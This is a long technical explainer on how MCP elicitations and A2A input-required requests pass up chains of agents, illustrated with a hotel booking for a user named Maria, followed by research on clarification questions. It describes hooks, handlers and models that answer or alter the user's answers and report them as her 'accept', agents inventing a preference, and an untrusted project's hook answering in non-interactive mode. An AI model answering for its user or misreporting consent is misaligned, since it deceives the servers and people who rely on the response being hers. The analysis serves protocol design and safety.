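In the example, only the user can reliably supply her username, but any competent model can supply the capital of France. The hotel could sensibly use sampling to translate a guest's note to reception. If it used sampling to ask whether Maria would rather have a refundable room, it would get a plausible guess from the model instead of Maria's answer.

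The two responses also differ in whether they identify who answered. A sampling response has the role "assistant" and includes the name of the model that produced it. An elicitation response contains an action and, usually, some data, but has no field for who filled in the form. The server is meant to infer that the user did, because it asked the user. If a client passed an elicitation request to its model and sent back the result as an "accept", the response could be identical to one from Maria.

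The July 2026 revision deprecated sampling. The feature will keep working for at least twelve months, and removing it will take a separate proposal, but new software shouldn't adopt it. Servers that want a model's help should call a model provider directly. A model that the hotel calls will have only the information the hotel gives it, so it can't guess what Maria wants any better than the hotel can. The same revision also deprecated the request that asks the client for a list of folders. If both features are removed, elicitation will be the only kind of request a server can make this way.

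### Questions during long jobs

Repeating a call suits short operations but would be wasteful for a job that has already run for three hours. An optional extension called Tasks covers long-running jobs. Tasks were an experimental part of the core protocol in November 2025, and the July 2026 revision redesigned them and moved them into the extension.

Suppose the hotel needs a day to confirm a group booking. Its server can answer the tool call with a task identifier if the client has declared that it supports the extension. The client then checks the task's status periodically. If the server needs a choice from the user, it changes the status to `input_required` and includes the question in the same format as before. The client sends the answer in a `tasks/update` message, and the task continues without the client repeating the original call. Each question has a label that the server may not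 reuse during the task, and the server should ignore a second answer to the same question.

This resembles A2A's input-required state in both name and behaviour, but the question inside the task is still an elicitation. The Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* requires the client to treat it like an elicitation that arrived directly, with the same duties towards the user. Under the specification, clients should also avoid showing the same request "to the user or model" twice. The wording probably includes the model because a task can also contain sampling requests. It does not permit clients to send the model a question meant for the user.

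As in A2A, a task can expire before the answer arrives. The server may set a lifetime for the task. When that time runs out, the server can mark the task as failed and later delete it.

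## How does a question travel up a chain of several agents?

A2A connects one client to one remote agent, and MCP connects one client to one server. Neither protocol forwards a question beyond that connection, so each intermediary has to implement the forwarding itself. For example, a question from the hotel's server reaches Maria only if the booking agent asks her assistant and the assistant then asks her.

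Software support for passing questions up a chain is patchy. One developer asked for "human in the loop propagation from a remote agent to upstream caller", among other features, in *Native Support for A2A Protocol*, a thread on the forum of LangChain, which makes the agent framework LangGraph. Google offers an A2A extension for its Agent Development Kit, partly to prevent outputs from being lost when several agents are nested inside a remote one.

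### Authorisation requests

A2A has a rule for relaying a pause up a chain, but it applies only to the "auth-required" state. Under section 7.6.2 of the A2A specification, a client that receives a task in this state while working as an agent on someone else's task may set its own task to auth-required. Its caller can then do the same, creating "a chain of Tasks" that all wait for one authorisation.

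Suppose the booking agent uses a payment agent, which needs Maria's approval before it charges her company's account. The payment agent pauses its task, the booking agent then pauses task-77, and the assistant shows Maria the request. The booking agent should follow the same rules as the payment agent, so it has to attach its own explanation of what it needs, either by copying the payment agent's wording or by writing something new.

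Maria's approval doesn't have to retrace this route, since the credential can go straight to the payment agent. The booking agent then has to detect that the payment agent is working again and update task-77, and the assistant has to detect that update. If the booking agent misses the payment agent's change of status, task-77 can stay paused after the payment has gone through.

AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), a post from a project that builds identity software for agents, describes the request as moving up the chain to "ultimately someone" who can decide. The specification doesn't guarantee this, because relaying is optional ("MAY") and any client along the way may satisfy the request itself.

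The post also quotes a working draft of the specification, which leaves open what the resulting authorisation covers, how long it lasts and how to revoke it. Under the draft, an agent can't assume that a credential obtained this way covers later messages on the same task, unless the implementation, the issuer or an extension provides for it.

This matters more in a long chain, where the approver is several agents away from the action. AGNTCY wants the approver to see both the job they delegated and the specific action awaiting approval, because neither is enough to judge by alone. But an A2A message has no field that names the action, so each agent has to infer it from the content. AGNTCY sketches an extension to fill this gap, but nobody has registered one.

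### Requests for information

The A2A specification has no equivalent rule for input-required. Its description of that state covers a single hop and doesn't mention a client that is itself serving a task for another client.

An intermediary can still relay the question in the same way, since an agent may pause its own task when it needs more input. But the booking agent's developers have no instruction to do this, so neither Maria nor the hotel can count on it.

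The omission is a little odd, because information depends on the chain more than a credential does. Maria can send a credential directly to the agent that needs it, but her preference for a refundable room normally has to come back down through every agent that passed the question up. Each of those agents has to match her answer to the right question from the agent below it.

### The hotel question, hop by hop

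Suppose the booking agent is built to relay questions. The agent calls the hotel's booking tool, and the hotel's server returns its form with the two rates.

On this hop the booking agent is the MCP client, so it has MCP's duties to the user, such as making clear which server sent the request. An agent with its own connection to the user can meet these duties directly. Cloudflare's *Agents can respond to MCP elicitation requests* (2026) describes agents that show the user which server sent the request, the reason for it and the input requested. The booking agent has no direct connection to Maria, so it can meet these duties only through the assistant.

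The booking agent must also have declared that it supports forms. It can support them only if the assistant can reach Maria, and core A2A gives the booking agent no way to find out whether the assistant can. An A2A client can list the output formats it accepts and the extensions it wants to use, but it has no standard way to declare that it can ask a person a question.

Developers can also block the route by accident. In the official Python toolkit for the Model Context Protocol, a client that has no code for handling elicitation returns an error for every such question, and the tool call fails with the message "Elicitation not supported".

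Next, the booking agent has to turn the form into an A2A message. Neither protocol defines this conversion. A similar one exists within MCP, where FastMCP, a toolkit for building MCP servers, handles a question from a background job by setting the job's status to `input_required`, notifying the client, waiting for the input and then resuming the job. To cross from MCP to A2A, the booking agent's developers have to design their own conversion. A careful one would put the hotel's message in a text part and add a data part like this:

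```json
{
  "data": {
    "askedBy": "the hotel's booking server",
    "question": "choose_rate",
    "reason": "No refundable room is available under 200 euros.",
    "options": [
      {"value": "A", "title": "180 euros, non-refundable"},
      {"value": "B", "title": "215 euros, refundable"}
    ],
    "answerMustBe": "exactly one of the values above"
  }
}
```

The booking agent's developers made up these field names, so the assistant may still misread them.

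A careless conversion would be a single sentence, such as "Would you prefer a refundable room?" This omits the schema, so the assistant can't check whether the hotel will accept a given answer. Maria doesn't get the options either, so she can't see that a refundable room costs 35 euros more and exceeds her limit. She also isn't told why anyone is asking, and may assume that a refundable room is available within her budget. Because the message omits the hotel's name and comes from the booking agent with the role `ROLE_AGENT`, the assistant can't tell that the question began elsewhere.

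The assistant then shows the question to Maria. A2A has no rules for this step, and details can change again if the assistant's language model rewords the question.

Suppose Maria replies, "The refundable one, as long as it's under 220." The assistant sends this to task-77, and the booking agent must fit it into the hotel's form, which accepts only "A" or "B". It chooses "B", but the form has no place for her condition, so the booking agent has to store the 220-euro limit and check any new price from the hotel against it.

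Refusals can lose detail too. MCP distinguishes a user who declined from one who closed the window, but an A2A reply has no field for this distinction. If Maria writes "Neither, I'll stay with a friend", the booking agent has to recognise this as a `decline`. If the assistant reports only that she dismissed the question, `cancel` would be the closer match.

Once it has an answer, the booking agent repeats its call to the hotel. The hotel books the room, the booking agent marks task-77 "completed", and the assistant tells Maria. For all this to work, each intermediary must have kept records for both of its connections:

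| Intermediary | Records for the downstream side | Records for the upstream side |
|---|---|---|
| Booking agent | The hotel server's address, the tool's name and arguments, the label `choose_rate`, the form, and the `requestState` string | `task-77`, `ctx-12`, and the client they belong to |
| Assistant | The booking agent's address, `task-77` and `ctx-12` | Maria's conversation and the question on her screen |

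The booking agent doesn't need to keep the number of its first MCP request, because the repeated call gets a new one.

No standard identifier spans the whole chain. In A2A, the remote agent creates the task identifier, so an identifier from one hop has no meaning on the next. A message can list related tasks in its `referenceTaskIds` field, but that doesn't give an agent access to tasks held elsewhere. A Model Context Protocol server can put its own identifier into `requestState` to track a question, but the booking agent isn't allowed to read it.

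The link between the hotel's question and Maria's task therefore exists only in the booking agent's records. If the agent loses that link, her answer will still reach a valid task, but the agent will have no record of which call to repeat.

The return trip can also fail because the software doesn't resume properly. *fix(samples): make a2a human-in-the-loop sample resume after confirmation*, by vaibhav-patel, describes a sample program for Google's Agent Development Kit in which a manager approves a reimbursement through a remote agent. After the approval, the task never completes unless the user explicitly asks for a retry. This is one bug in one sample, but developers are meant to learn from that code.

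### The last hop to the user's screen

The assistant and the app on Maria's screen may be separate programs, which adds another hop. The Agent Client Protocol (not the Agent Communication Protocol that IBM merged into A2A) covers this hop, connecting agents to user-facing applications such as code editors. Its version of elicitation became stable in July 2026 and borrows MCP's forms, web pages and three response actions. Unlike an MCP server, the agent sends its question directly over an open connection, and it can wait for the answer or carry on with other work.

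The design allows agents to relay questions. A request can include a `toolCallId` that links it to a tool call. In the proposal's example, an MCP server sends a question while the agent is using one of its tools, and the agent has to pass it on. *zeph-acp 0.21.4* (Andrei G, 2026) provides open-source code for the last hop, forwarding an agent's question to the editor and returning the response.

The Agent Client Protocol has several rules to prevent problems when software forwards questions. An agent that forwards questions for an MCP server must not copy the application's list of supported question types unchanged. An empty list means "no questions" in the Agent Client Protocol but "forms" in MCP, so the server could send forms that the application can't display. An application that can't display a form should return an error rather than `decline` or `cancel`, because those report a choice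 by the user.

The application must also clearly identify the agent that is asking. In Maria's case, that agent is the assistant, although the question came from the hotel. She will see the hotel's name only if the assistant includes it in the question.

The proposal also lists ways applications could use elicitation, such as to "cache elicitation history" and suggest answers based on earlier ones. If Maria chose a refundable room in spring because she was waiting for a visa, the application might suggest the same choice for a trip in autumn. This saves effort, but she may no longer be waiting for a visa.

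The application must still let her review a form before sending it, so it may suggest the old answer but not submit it without her. A2A doesn't require this of the assistant, which could store her spring answer and reuse it without showing her anything.

### Proxies and gateways

Companies can place a gateway between agents and tools to control what passes between them. (Gateway manuals often call the tool's server "upstream", the reverse of what the word means in a delegation chain.) A gateway can relay a question and its answer without interpreting either, as Aklivity's Model Context Protocol gateway does.

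A gateway can also stop a question from being asked. *Use elicitation with your AgentCore gateway*, a manual from Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes a gateway that tells a server it supports elicitation only if the client behind it has declared support. If the server asks anyway under the older design, it gets a "method not found" error. AWS advises server developers to prepare a fallback, such as using default values or skipping the operation.

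Skipping the operation would leave Maria without a room, but the assistant could at least find out that the booking hadn't happened. Using a default value is riskier, because the hotel's server would choose a rate for her and the result might not show that there had been a choice.

Before July 2026, a gateway that served many users also had to work out where to send each question. bogdanmariusc10 (2026) proposed code for IBM's gateway that returns each question to the session that started the call. A routing mistake could have shown Maria's question to another customer. Now the question comes back as the response to the call, so the gateway can send it where it would send an ordinary result. AWS's gateway forwards the `requestState` string without storing it, and the server is still responsible for checking it.

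Some gateways make requests of their own. A gateway policy from the integration software company MuleSoft returns a task in the auth-required state when an A2A request lacks a required second access token. The response keeps any task and context identifiers the client supplied, and its message has the role "agent", so a client could easily mistake the gateway's request for one from the remote agent.

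### Time limits and an absent principal

A question has to be answered within the time limits at every hop, so the shortest limit matters most. With the default settings of MCP's Python toolkit, the hotel's `requestState` string expires after ten minutes. If the assistant polls task-77 every five minutes, up to half of that time can pass before it sees the question. Another A2A agent in the chain, polling at the same interval, could use up the rest before Maria saw the question. Streams and webhooks avoid most of this delay.

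Prompt delivery doesn't help if Maria is on a two-hour flight with her phone off. Task-77 can stay paused until she lands, but by then the hotel's string will have expired. The booking agent has to call the hotel again and will probably get a new form. It can reasonably use Maria's answer if the offers match the ones she saw, but it should ask her again if they have changed. To compare them, it must have kept the first form.

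The current MCP design lets the hotel's server discard the question while it waits, but the booking agent has to store it for as long as Maria might take to answer. In their proposal for the Model Context Protocol, Roth, McCaffrey and Zimmerman write that servers can reduce storage costs by deleting pending questions early, but this gives users less time to respond. The booking agent faces the same trade-off.

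The question can also get lost at the last hop, between the assistant and Maria. Under the Agent Client Protocol, if Maria closes the prompt, the assistant receives `cancel` and may use a default, ask again later or give up. If she never sees the prompt, there may be no response at all. When a session closes, the agent must cancel every question tied to it. An assistant that keeps no copy of the question will then have nothing to show Maria when she comes back, even though task-77 would still be waiting for her answer.

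Approval systems often allow even less time. AGNTCY's system, for example, sends a notification to a registered device and waits for a response until a short timer runs out. AGNTCY proposes setting the A2A task to auth-required when a call needs approval, so that the request could wait further up the chain. Parts of that design don't exist yet, and it covers only approvals, so how a question about refundability is handled would still depend on what the intermediaries' developers had built.

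## Does a person answer, or an intermediate model?

A person, a model, or ordinary code may answer. The MCP specification assumes a person will, while A2A leaves the reply to the caller. Neither protocol has a standard place in the reply to record who gave it. In practice, who answers depends on how the client's end of the connection is built and configured.

### What the specifications require

The Model Context Protocol has always defined elicitation as a request to the user. The June 2025 revision introduced it as a way for servers to request information "from users through the client", and the current revision keeps that phrase. The current revision also defines each response action by what the user did: `accept`, for example, means the user "explicitly approved and submitted with data". None of the definitions covers an answer from anyone else, so a client that returns `accept` without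 involving the user falsely reports that the user approved.

The requirement to let users review a form before sending it also assumes there is a user, but the Model Context Protocol lets developers use "any interface pattern that suits their needs". Suppose Maria writes a script that always picks the cheaper hotel rate. She never sees the form, but she chose the rule, so she could argue that she reviewed the answer in advance. That argument is much weaker if her employer wrote the script.

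In the Model Context Protocol's description of multi round-trip requests, the client gathers information from "the user or other sources" before it repeats the call. "Other sources" probably means the model that answers a sampling request and the client, which can supply a list of folders, because the description covers both kinds of request as well as elicitation. The phrase could also be read as allowing something other than the user to answer an elicitation, but the accompanying diagram for an elicitation shows the client prompting the user.

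A2A's input-required state calls for "user input", but any message from the client has the user role, so the answer needn't come from a person. Developers also use the state for different needs. *A2A protocol*, part of the documentation for the Rust agent toolkit adk-rs, says a task ends in input-required when the agent is waiting for confirmation of a tool call, consent to an authorisation, or the result of a long-running tool. Maria should give the confirmation and the consent, but another program may supply the tool result. A caller that treated all three alike would either ask her for data she doesn't have or give consent in her name.

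### Who chooses the answerer

Most toolkits let the developer decide who or what answers. The developer registers a function, called a handler or hook, and the toolkit runs it when a question arrives and sends back whatever it returns. The function might show a person a form, look up a stored value or call a language model.

Software can therefore pass a question to a person, answer it with the developer's code, answer it with a model, or have no way to get an answer. One toolkit may support several of these, so its defaults and sample code matter because many developers will start from them.

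### Questions that go to a person

According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, opens a dialog for the user by default when an MCP server requests input during a tool call. Selecting "Decline" sends `decline`, and pressing Escape sends `cancel`.

AG2's *Advanced*, a page in the agent framework's manual, describes a similar arrangement for A2A. When a remote agent's task enters the `input-required` state, AG2 calls `hitl_hook` ("human in the loop") and continues the task with the reply that the function returns. The sample hook displays only the fixed text "server asks input>" and reads a line from the keyboard, so a developer who copies it should check that the person can also see the remote agent's question.

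By default, the AG2 client waits indefinitely for the hook, but a developer can set a limit with `input_required_timeout`. The final response text doesn't include the remote agent's question, so someone who reads only the result may not realise that a question was asked or know how it was answered.

In the sample code for `configureElicitationHandlers`, a function in Cloudflare's toolkit, both forms and web pages are passed to `forwardToUser`, which raises an error until the developer writes the code that shows the question. The sample encourages developers to ask the user, but the code doesn't enforce this.

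A sample program can also ask a person and still misreport the answer. The Model Context Protocol's C# toolkit includes a console program that prints the server's message and reads typed replies. It has code for yes-or-no, number and text fields but none for menus, and it returns `accept` whatever the person typed. If the hotel sent its menu of two rates, the program would print the question, skip the menu and return `accept` without a rate. The hotel's server would have to detect that the required field was missing.

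### Questions that the developer's code answers

The Ruby toolkit's sample handler in the Model Context Protocol's *Multi-Round-Trip Results* accepts every request with the name "Alice", without asking anyone. The developer registers a handler through `on_elicitation`. After it responds, the toolkit automatically repeats the call and returns only the final result, so the code that made the call may get no indication that the server requested information.

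The fixed name is only there for demonstration, but it shows that the toolkit doesn't check whether a user took part.

Another toolkit for Model Context Protocol clients, mcp-use, provides a helper called `acceptWithDefaults`, which accepts a form with the server's default values. The setup sample does this for every form, but it waits for a person to press Enter after a web page opens. The React sample also accepts forms with their defaults.

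If the hotel had preselected the non-refundable rate, either sample would return that rate as an accepted answer without showing Maria the form, so the hotel would in effect answer its own question. If Maria saw the pre-filled form, she could at least change the rate.

Claude Code can also skip its dialog if the user's setup includes an `Elicitation` hook. The hook can accept, decline or cancel the request, and its response goes to the server. In Anthropic's example, an issue-tracking server requests a project key and a script fills in "DOCS". The script answers only when the project key is the form's only field, and every other request goes to the dialog.

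This is a sensible use of a hook because the project's key doesn't change between requests, and the narrow check sends unexpected questions to the user. A hook could choose a hotel rate just as easily, but the right rate depends on the trip.

An `ElicitationResult` hook runs after the user responds and can replace the response. It could change Maria's choice from the refundable room to the non-refundable one. It also runs when she declines, and Anthropic warns that a hook that doesn't check whether the user declined can turn a declined request into an accepted one.

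The user may not have written the hook. Claude Code loads hooks from the user's own settings, from files in a shared project and from policies that an organisation's administrators control. In an interactive session, the user must accept a trust dialog for the folder before hooks from settings files run. Non-interactive sessions, started with the `-p` flag, skip this dialog and treat the folder as trusted. If a user runs Claude Code this way in a stranger's project, the stranger's hook can answer questions for the user. Anthropic advises users to review the project's settings files first.

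Developers can also make a question unnecessary by setting defaults. In Google's *Agent2Agent を使用したマルチエージェント システム*, a Japanese-language tutorial on systems that use A2A, the instructions for one agent list default code repositories and numbers of items to fetch, which the agent must use if its caller doesn't specify any. This saves an exchange of messages and is fairly harmless when an agent is only fetching data, but a default hotel rate would commit Maria's money.

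### Questions that a model answers

None of these products sends an elicitation to a language model by default, but some let a model make part of the decision.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has an `approvals_reviewer` setting that defaults to `user`. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* also lists `guardian_subagent`, which sends eligible approval requests to a reviewing agent called Guardian. The reference describes this feature as experimental and off by default. The feature handles approvals, so it doesn't by itself mean that Guardian would answer a clarification request, such as which hotel rate to choose.

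Elicitations may pass through Guardian too. A diagram in *MCP Elicitations in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) shows Guardian assessing the risk of a form before the user sees it. If Guardian approves, the user fills in the form. Otherwise, the server receives `decline` and the user never sees the form. In this design, the model can decline a question on the user's behalf but can't answer it. Vaughan's article is an independent account, and OpenAI's description of the setting doesn't mention elicitations.

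Claude Code has a similar partial restriction. Some of its hooks can send a decision to a language model or a subagent, but Anthropic doesn't allow these for elicitations, where a hook can only be a shell command, a web request or a call to an MCP tool. A model can still answer, though less conveniently, because the command or web service can call one.

A model is more likely to answer when one agent calls another. When Codex runs as an MCP server, it sends its approval requests to the calling client as elicitations. According to OpenAI, the client can reply `approved`, `approved_for_session`, `denied` or `abort`. If the client is another agent, its developer may let that agent's model choose the reply. `approved_for_session` also makes Codex approve similar actions automatically for the rest of the session, so a single answer from a model could authorise many commands.

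The same can happen over A2A without any special setting. Suppose Maria's assistant lets its language model call the booking agent as a tool. The booking agent's question then comes back to the model as text. The model may pass the question to Maria, or it may write "Book the non-refundable room" and send that to the open task. Whether Maria sees the question depends on the model, unless the developer has written code that detects the input-required state and passes the question to her.

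The developer can instruct the model to pass questions to the user, but the model may not always do so. Code that always opens a dialog when the task state changes is more dependable, but it would also interrupt the user with questions the assistant could safely answer.

### Questions that nobody can answer

Some software has no way to get a question answered. Workato's workflow automation tool has an action that sends a task to an A2A agent. Workato's *A2A Protocol* describes a synchronous mode in which the workflow checks the task every minute and continues only once the task reaches a terminal state. Input-required isn't a terminal state, so if the booking agent asked a question, the workflow would keep waiting. By default, the action would fail with an error after 300 seconds, with the question still unanswered.

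Workato also has an asynchronous mode, which returns the task identifier immediately. The workflow can then check the task's status and resume the task by sending a message with the same identifier. Someone has to build those steps, and the message could come from a person or from another part of the workflow.

Whether the client prompts a person can also depend on which task state the remote agent uses. AG2 runs its `hitl_hook` for input-required, but for auth-required it raises an error and leaves the developer to supply credentials separately and try again. A remote agent that needs Maria's approval for a payment might use either state, so she might get a prompt from one agent but not from another.

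A missing handler usually causes an error too. With mcp-use, a tool call that needs input fails if the developer hasn't registered a handler. The Model Context Protocol's Ruby toolkit raises an error that includes the questions, so the developer's code can still collect answers and repeat the call.

Unlike an error, an automatic `decline` falsely indicates that Maria made a choice. According to OpenAI, Codex automatically rejects prompts from MCP servers when `mcp_elicitations`, the setting that controls whether they can appear, is false. OpenClaw, an agent platform that works with Codex, declines an approval request if it can't map the request's form to its own approval process.

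These refusals are safer than automatic approvals when the question is whether to delete a file. They work less well when the hotel asks which of two rates Maria prefers. A server may offer alternatives after a `decline`, so the hotel might look for other rooms when she would have taken either rate. An error would show that the question hadn't reached her.

### When the client doesn't support elicitation

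Some clients can't receive an elicitation at all. Vercel's *Form mode vs URL mode in MCP elicitation* compares ten clients as of August 2026. Eight support forms, including Visual Studio Code, Cursor, Claude Code and Codex. Google's Gemini CLI and Anthropic's Claude.ai support neither forms nor web pages.

Support for web pages is less common. Vercel gives an unqualified "yes" to only three clients: Visual Studio Code, Codex and Cloudflare's toolkit. Claude Code's documentation describes the feature, but an open bug report describes it failing. A client that supports forms may not keep one open for long. Goose, an open-source agent from the payments company Block, times out after five minutes.

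Vercel has a stake in the comparison because it sells hosting for MCP servers and makes one of the ten clients, though it took the figures from each client's documentation, changelog or source code. The comparison covers well-known products, so it doesn't show how common support is among the many agents that companies build for themselves. It shows whether a client can ask a user, but not how often a person answers, and none of the manuals gives that figure.

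A client that supports elicitation may not use the July 2026 design. The TypeScript toolkit doesn't use the new revision by default, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*, which was written for a beta version of the toolkit before the revision was final. Vercel advises developers whose servers work with both old and new clients to keep a separate way of delivering questions to each.

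If the client hasn't declared support, the hotel's server can refuse to continue, choose a rate itself, or return the question as ordinary tool output.

The server's clearest option is to refuse the call. The July 2026 revision has a standard error for this, and according to Vercel, the error names the capability the client lacks. A sample server for the Model Context Protocol's C# toolkit fails the call with the message "Client does not support elicitation". The booking doesn't happen, but the assistant's developer can find out why.

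If the hotel chooses a rate itself, its interests may affect the choice. It might prefer to sell the non-refundable room because the booking is certain, or the refundable one because it costs more. A well-designed server would at least include the other rate in its result.

Returning the question as ordinary output keeps the choice open but changes who receives it. The hotel could send this result:

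```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      {
        "type": "text",
        "text": "Not booked yet. Rate A: 180 euros, non-refundable. Rate B: 215 euros, refundable. Ask the guest, then call book_room again with the chosen rate."
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

As far as MCP is concerned, this call is complete. The text goes to the calling model in the same way as a weather report or a list of search results would. The model can pass the question to Maria, but it can also call the tool again at once:

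```json
{
  "name": "book_room",
  "arguments": {"checkIn": "2026-11-09", "nights": 1, "rate": "A"}
}
```

No elicitation has taken place, so the duty to let the user review the response doesn't apply. The words "Ask the guest" are only an instruction to a model. The host may ask Maria to approve the second call, as the specification recommends, but if the approval prompt shows only `"rate": "A"`, she can't tell what she is giving up.

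For servers that need to carry information between calls, the Model Context Protocol recommends returning an explicit identifier, which the model passes back as an argument. This works well for a shopping basket, where the model only has to copy the identifier, but when a hotel's server returns two rates, the model has to choose which identifier to copy.

Who answers a given question therefore depends on what the client declares. If the assistant supports forms, then under the specification Maria is expected to answer. Otherwise, the server may give the question to a model.

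### What the asker sees

Suppose the hotel does send a form and gets a response. The table shows what its server receives in different situations.

| What happened at the client | Action | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Maria read the form and chose the non-refundable room | `accept` | A |
| A handler returned the hotel's preselected rate | `accept` | A |
| A Claude Code hook answered instead of Maria | `accept` | A |
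| Maria chose the refundable room, and a hook changed her answer | `accept` | A |
| A handler asked a language model | `accept` | A |
| Maria declined both rates | `decline` | none |
| Codex rejected the form automatically | `decline` | none |

The five acceptances can be identical, and so can the two refusals. An elicitation result doesn't identify who answered, and the Model Context Protocol has no field for recording whether anyone saw the form or whether software changed the answer.

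The repeated request to the hotel's server can also include the client application's name and version, as in an example from the Model Context Protocol. Servers must also tie an elicitation to a client and a user identity. If Maria has logged in, the hotel can learn that the answer came through her assistant and under her account, but a hook or a model running in the assistant would use the same name and account.

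In a longer chain, even this information may not identify Maria. When the booking agent calls the hotel, the application name is the booking agent's, and the account may be the travel company's.

A false answer to a form can produce a booking. A web page gives the hotel slightly better evidence of whether the requested step took place. According to Anthropic, if a Claude Code hook returns `accept` for a web-page request, the page never opens. The hotel can see that nobody has entered a card number, so the false `accept` won't produce a payment.

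An A2A reply also has no standard field to identify who or what answered. AG2 would send the booking agent the same message whether `hitl_hook` read "Book the non-refundable room" from Maria's keyboard or got that sentence from a model. Developers can add their own field, but the recipient has to know what it means and decide whether to believe it.

The client may have the missing information. When a hook answers an elicitation, Claude Code's debug log contains a line that ends with "Elicitation resolved by hook" and the answer. Someone investigating Maria's booking could find that line on her machine if she had started Claude Code with debugging on. The hotel would have received only the `accept`.

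## Do agents ask when they should, and can a model answer for the user?

A question about refundability helps Maria only if the booking agent notices that her preference is missing, asks, and gets an answer that matches what she wants. Researchers have tested models on each of these steps, mostly with coding tasks, chat and simulated customer service. They didn't set out to test A2A or MCP, so their results don't show how well either protocol works.

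### Does asking improve the result?

The clearest gains come from software tasks. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used 500 real programming problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that runs tests on each solution. Human reviewers had judged the problem descriptions complete enough to work from, so the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite each one as a vague summary. They then tested six models from 2024 and 2025 with the full description, with only the summary, and with the summary plus the chance to question a simulated user. GPT-4o played that user and had the full description.

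All six models solved significantly more problems when they could ask than when they had only the summary, with a relative gain of up to 74 percent. But asking didn't fully make up for the missing detail. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 percent of the result it got with the full description, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54 percent.

These gains are probably larger than an ordinary user would see. The researchers told GPT-4o to make the summaries too abstract for a model to solve the problem, and naturally vague reports tend to keep more concrete details, such as error messages. The simulated user also knew which files needed changing, and the full description didn't include this. Five of the six models did better on the problems where they obtained this information. The exception, Qwen 3 Coder, often searched the code for the files after the user had told it where they were.

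The effects were much smaller in an experiment with newer models. Allaham, Vempaty and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Specifications*, studied 189 tasks in which a model writes a formal specification for a program. A specification's precondition describes the inputs the program must handle, and its postcondition describes what must be true of the output. The models wrote both in Lean, a language that lets a computer check such statements.

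In the baseline, a model wrote the Lean specification directly from the task description. In the other condition, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 first questioned a simulated developer, with a limit of either three or ten questions. The agent then wrote a fuller description in plain language, which the model used to write the Lean specification. A specification counted as correct only if it compiled and passed the benchmark's logical checks.

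| Model that wrote the Lean | No questions | Up to 3 questions | Up to 10 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.3% | 57.7% | 56.1% |
| GPT-5.6 | 59.3% | 65.6% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.8% | 64.6% | 64.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.5% | 64.0% | 60.3% |

None of the eight changes from the baseline is statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The strongest case is GPT-5.6 when allowed up to three questions, where 24 tasks went from wrong to right and 12 went from right to wrong. If asking made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 6.5 percent of the time.

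The higher limit didn't raise the score for any of the four models, although the agent asked about seven questions per task instead of about 2.6. The agent decided when to stop, and the researchers ran a new dialogue for each combination, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of longer dialogues.

The results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggest that a model can get a good answer and then fail to use it. When it could ask up to ten questions, it wrote complete preconditions for six more tasks, but 19 fewer of its postconditions were sound. Allaham and colleagues think the model lost some of the clarified information when it turned the fuller description into Lean. Maria's 220-euro condition could be lost the same way when the booking agent fills in the hotel's form.

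Chat assistants may benefit too, but it's harder to tell by how much. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) introduces VagueBench, a benchmark built from questions that people had put to a commercial assistant. Its test set has 250 complete requests, each with two vaguer versions. For example, the vaguest version of a request for a five-point summary of an article's economic implications is "Help me work on this article". A simulated user has the complete request and reveals a missing detail only when the model asks for it. The final answer gets a score from 0 to 1, which is higher if it covers what the user wanted and lower if it makes unsupported assumptions.

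The simplest comparison tests Qwen3.5-27B with and without a prompt that encourages it to ask for clarification. With the prompt, the model asked for clarification on 47.2 percent of the vaguest requests, up from 2.0 percent, and its score on them rose from 0.38 to 0.50. When requests kept the details and left only the user's goal unclear, its score rose only slightly, from 0.49 to 0.52.

Zhang and colleagues also trained the model to ask better questions, which raised its score on the vaguest requests to 0.67. But its score on complete requests also rose, from 0.58 to 0.74, though it asked questions on only 5.2 percent of them. Some of the gain must therefore come from training that improved the model's answers even when it asked nothing.

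### The simulated user already knows the answer

In all three experiments, the researchers gave the simulated user the missing information. Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave it the full problem description, and Zhang and colleagues gave it the complete request. The simulated developer in the Lean experiment had test inputs and the reference solution, including the intended precondition and postcondition.

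This is a reasonable way to test whether a model can ask a useful question and use the reply. It doesn't show what happens when an intermediary answers, because the intermediary may not know the answer. Maria, for example, never told her assistant what she would pay for the right to cancel.

The difference depends on how well each party can guess. Suppose, with invented figures, that the booking agent would guess Maria's preference correctly 60 percent of the time and her assistant 65 percent. If Maria always knows what she wants, asking her raises the chance of the right booking by 40 percentage points, while letting the assistant answer raises it by 5. If the assistant guesses less well than the booking agent, perhaps because it hasn't seen the offers, asking it lowers that chance.

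The experiments also leave out invented answers, which are the most worrying kind. Vijayvargiya and colleagues told their simulated user to reply "I don't have that information" when it lacked an answer, to stop it from making things up. An assistant that answers for Maria has no such rule unless its developer adds one. If the assistant invents a preference, the booking agent may treat it as her decision and be more confident in it than in its own guess.

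The researchers acknowledge much of this. Vijayvargiya and colleagues write that they weren't trying to simulate real users, and Zhang and colleagues call their gains a likely upper bound. Allaham and colleagues propose hiding parts of the reference solution from the simulated developer and having it omit details, express doubt and answer inconsistently, to see how quickly the results get worse. That would come closer to testing an intermediary, which knows only some of what the principal wants and has to either admit or hide that it doesn't know the rest.

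Real users are imperfect sources too, because they sometimes give partial answers or change the subject. Zhang and colleagues note that a shopper's preferences may also emerge or change during the conversation, which their benchmark can't capture because it fixes preferences in advance. Maria may have had no view on refundability until she saw that it cost 35 euros, in which case nobody could have known her answer beforehand.

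### How often do agents ask?

Models often don't ask for clarification when it could help. Zhang and colleagues tested seven models without any special prompt or training. On the vaguest requests, GPT-5.4 asked 10.8 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 8.4 percent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 3.6 percent. None of the four open models asked more often than Gemini. The researchers also reviewed 5,000 real requests to a commercial assistant and judged that more than half lacked critical information.

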